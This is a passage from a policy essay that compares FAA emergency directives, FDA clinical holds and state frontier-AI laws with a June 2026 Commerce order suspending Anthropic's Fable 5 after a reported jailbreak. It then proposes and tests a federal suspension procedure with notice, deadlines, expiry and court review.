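Aviation law also sets general limits on emergency orders. According to OpenJurist's *49 USC 46105*, an FAA order must include the findings of fact behind it, and in an emergency the agency may skip advance notice but must then begin a proceeding immediately. Anyone with a substantial interest in an order normally has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

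### Clinical holds

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company can begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency objects. To object, the FDA issues a clinical hold, which orders that company to delay a trial or suspend one that has started. The grounds for a hold are public and include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants. The FDA took comments on the proposed grounds before adopting them in 1987. Its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that several commenters objected to the criteria and procedures.

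The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, much as officials first approached Anthropic, but it must first try to resolve the problem with the company unless participants face immediate and serious risk. It must briefly explain the basis for the hold when imposing it and send a written explanation within 30 days. A hold can be partial, for example stopping only the highest dose. Once the company has answered every issue in the order, the FDA has 30 calendar days to reply in writing. The company can also appeal within the agency.

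According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA's comments to a company about its trial plans are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them. With a similar clause, OpenAI would have known in June whether it was free to ignore the request to limit GPT‑5.6, though it might still have complied.

| | Emergency directive (FAA) | Clinical hold (FDA) | Interim measure (EU AI Act) | June letter (Commerce) |
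|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unsafe condition that needs immediate action | Listed grounds, such as unreasonable risk to participants | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use |
| Deadline for officials | No fixed number of days for the published rule | 30 days for written reasons; 30 days to answer a full response | Hear the company as soon as possible | None |
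| Reasons | Description of the unsafe condition | Brief at first, then in writing | Exact grounds | The exports covered and the type of risk |
| Way out | Inspection and approved repair | Full response to the issues | Review, with no fixed end | Another letter |
| Publication | Federal Register | Usually none by the FDA | No express duty | Optional |

### Where aircraft and drugs differ from AI models

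Commerce can't copy the FAA's simple condition for lifting a restriction. A mechanic can check that an unsafe aircraft part, which fails the same way whoever is flying, has been replaced, but the danger of a jailbroken model depends on what an attacker does with it, and nobody can show that a patch will stop the next attacker. Commerce could instead require that the known technique no longer works and that testers have spent a set number of hours looking for variations, although meeting those conditions would prove less than an aircraft inspection does.

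When the FAA grounded the MD-11, it removed the danger from that aircraft's pylons. Withdrawing an AI model may not remove the danger, because a hacker who loses access to Fable 5 can try GPT-5.5. A government therefore needs to compare a model with rival products before it issues an order, which takes time that the FAA did not need.

The drug comparison fails mainly because of scale. A hold usually affects a limited number of trial participants, most of whom don't yet depend on the product. Lutnick's letter removed a model that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The FDA's deadlines are also much too long for that situation, since the agency has 30 days to explain a hold in writing and the whole June shutdown was shorter than that.

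Secrecy is also a weakness of the FDA's system. The agency generally keeps holds on trials confidential to protect companies' secrets, so investors often learn of them from the companies, as they did with the chip letters. Confidentiality is easier to defend for a trial than for a product that hospitals and banks already rely on.

### State laws on frontier developers

California and New York have general rules for frontier developers, but neither state's law lets officials order a company to hold back a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they launch a model, explain how they assessed its catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or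 within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that would also have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which would have been the most obvious basis for stopping a release.

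These laws would still have helped in June, because a federal official deciding whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous could have started with the published risk assessments for it and its competitors. But an assessment written before launch couldn't have covered a jailbreak found afterwards.

### Proposals for a federal procedure

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz. This power would be stronger than any in the state laws. Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up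 AI development. They would publish summaries of the results and have at least one independent evaluator review them. In an essay published the same day, Dario Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and called for "more serious and binding regulation".

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, would keep the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 but change who runs them. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.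 She also wants NIST, the standards agency, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early.

Her assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Pentagon would appoint them, and several work mainly for it. Anthropic, which is in court against the Pentagon, might not regard them as neutral. They would still be better than a single official checking their own standard.

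Two House bills, the "AI Kill Switch Act" and the BIS licensing bill, which sets a 60-day limit on unpublished letters, address other parts of the problem.

None of these proposals includes everything that was missing in June. Anthropic's is the most specific about published criteria, because it names the dangers and the developers it covers. However, the word "catastrophic" still leaves a lot to officials' judgment. Liu would publish the criteria for partners but leave the threshold for models classified. Only the BIS bill deals with expiry and later publication.

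Notice and appeal get less attention. The outside evaluation Anthropic proposes would give a company evidence to use before any dispute began, but not the right to answer an order, which the five senators who wrote in August requested. Anthropic's later proposal to California would involve a judge before a restriction took effect, while the bipartisan Senate plan would do so only afterwards. A combined design could let officials impose a restriction on their own for a few days, then require a judge's approval to continue it.

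### Three objections

Any such procedure differs formally from licensing, because a developer may launch unless officials object and prove their grounds, whereas a licence applicant must wait for permission. Free-market critics will still call it licensing, and in practice the difference can disappear. If officials can stop a launch, a cautious company will ask them beforehand, and "we have no objection yet" starts to work like a refusal. The FDA's 30-day limit on silence helps with this, as does its rule that advice is not binding. Officials would still probably intervene more often with a clear legal power than with an awkward one. Critics who think most interventions are mistakes therefore have a good reason to prefer the awkward one, but they should compare a new procedure with the letters Commerce can already send, which have fewer limits.

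Large companies might also shape the system to their own advantage. Anthropic wrote a framework that requires testing it largely does already, and the cost of outside evaluation would matter less to it than to a smaller rival. The framework's revenue and spending thresholds protect start-ups from most of that burden, but a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt altogether. The choice of trusted partners could also involve favouritism, because early access to a strong model is valuable. This is a good reason to adopt Liu's published criteria.

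The third objection is that published reasons could teach attackers, because a detailed account of a jailbreak, unlike a report of a cracked pylon, gives people instructions for repeating it. Software companies usually fix a flaw before they publish the details. An agency could give the company the full technique, let outside experts see sensitive evidence in confidence, as the EU does, and tell the public only what kind of ability was exposed and how other models compared. Anthropic's statements in June described the technique in general terms while the dispute was still going on, which shows that such limited disclosure is possible. Some risk remains, because even confirming that a flaw exists encourages people to look for it.

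### The June case under a public procedure

Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 with the following terms. The deadlines are invented, but most of the ideas come from the systems described above.

- Officials may suspend a model if it gives outsiders a dangerous ability they could not get from other available tools.
- They may act without notice in an emergency, but must give the developer a written, unclassified summary of the evidence within three days.
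- Within seven days they must test comparable models and publish the order with a summary of the results.
- The order lapses after 14 days unless they renew it with published findings.
- The developer can challenge the order or its renewal in a federal appeals court.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's finding reaches the Treasury Secretary, who passes it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center gets the report from Amazon and sends it to Anthropic that evening, so Anthropic no longer has to guess which report officials are relying on.

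On Friday 12 June, the centre confirms that the jailbreak works but can't yet tell whether it gives attackers anything new. Anthropic says it doesn't. Officials who fear an attack that weekend may still suspend Fable 5, and everyone would lose it that night, as they did in reality. The procedure would not protect users during the first few days of a mistaken order, but it would probably keep Mythos 5 available. A way past Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to suspend a model that already had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners, many of whom were using it for defence. No one would need to decide whether remote use is an export, because the law would apply to the model itself.

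Under such a rule, officials would have had to put their reasons in writing by Monday 15 June. They actually gave journalists several reasons, including the jailbreak, the state of the government's own defences and suspected Chinese access. If the written reason were the jailbreak, Anthropic could reply with tests of other models. If it were Chinese access, the stated reason for suspending Fable 5 would no longer apply, and officials would need different evidence and probably a narrower order about particular customers.

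By Friday 19 June, the centre has run Amazon's tasks on GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Opus 4.8. If it gets the results Anthropic later published, the legal test is not met and Fable 5 returns after about a week instead of 18 days. If it finds that the jailbreak exposed much more, as Fox Business's sources claimed, the order continues, and customers and competitors can read why. Under a law that let officials restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whether or not rivals had it, officials would have to suspend GPT-5.5 too and would face far more opposition.

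The order will lapse on Friday 26 June unless officials renew it. Anthropic could challenge a renewal in court, and the judges would have a written record to examine. Even a fast court would probably need weeks to rule, but officials and judges dealing with a second order, against Anthropic or another developer, would then have a published decision to refer to.

This procedure is hardest to apply when the real evidence is classified. If officials suspected a China-linked group because of an intercepted message, the unclassified summary might contain little more than the accusation. Anthropic could answer questions about its own customers but could not challenge the message. A judge could read the message privately but would still have to decide how far to trust the agency that intercepted it.
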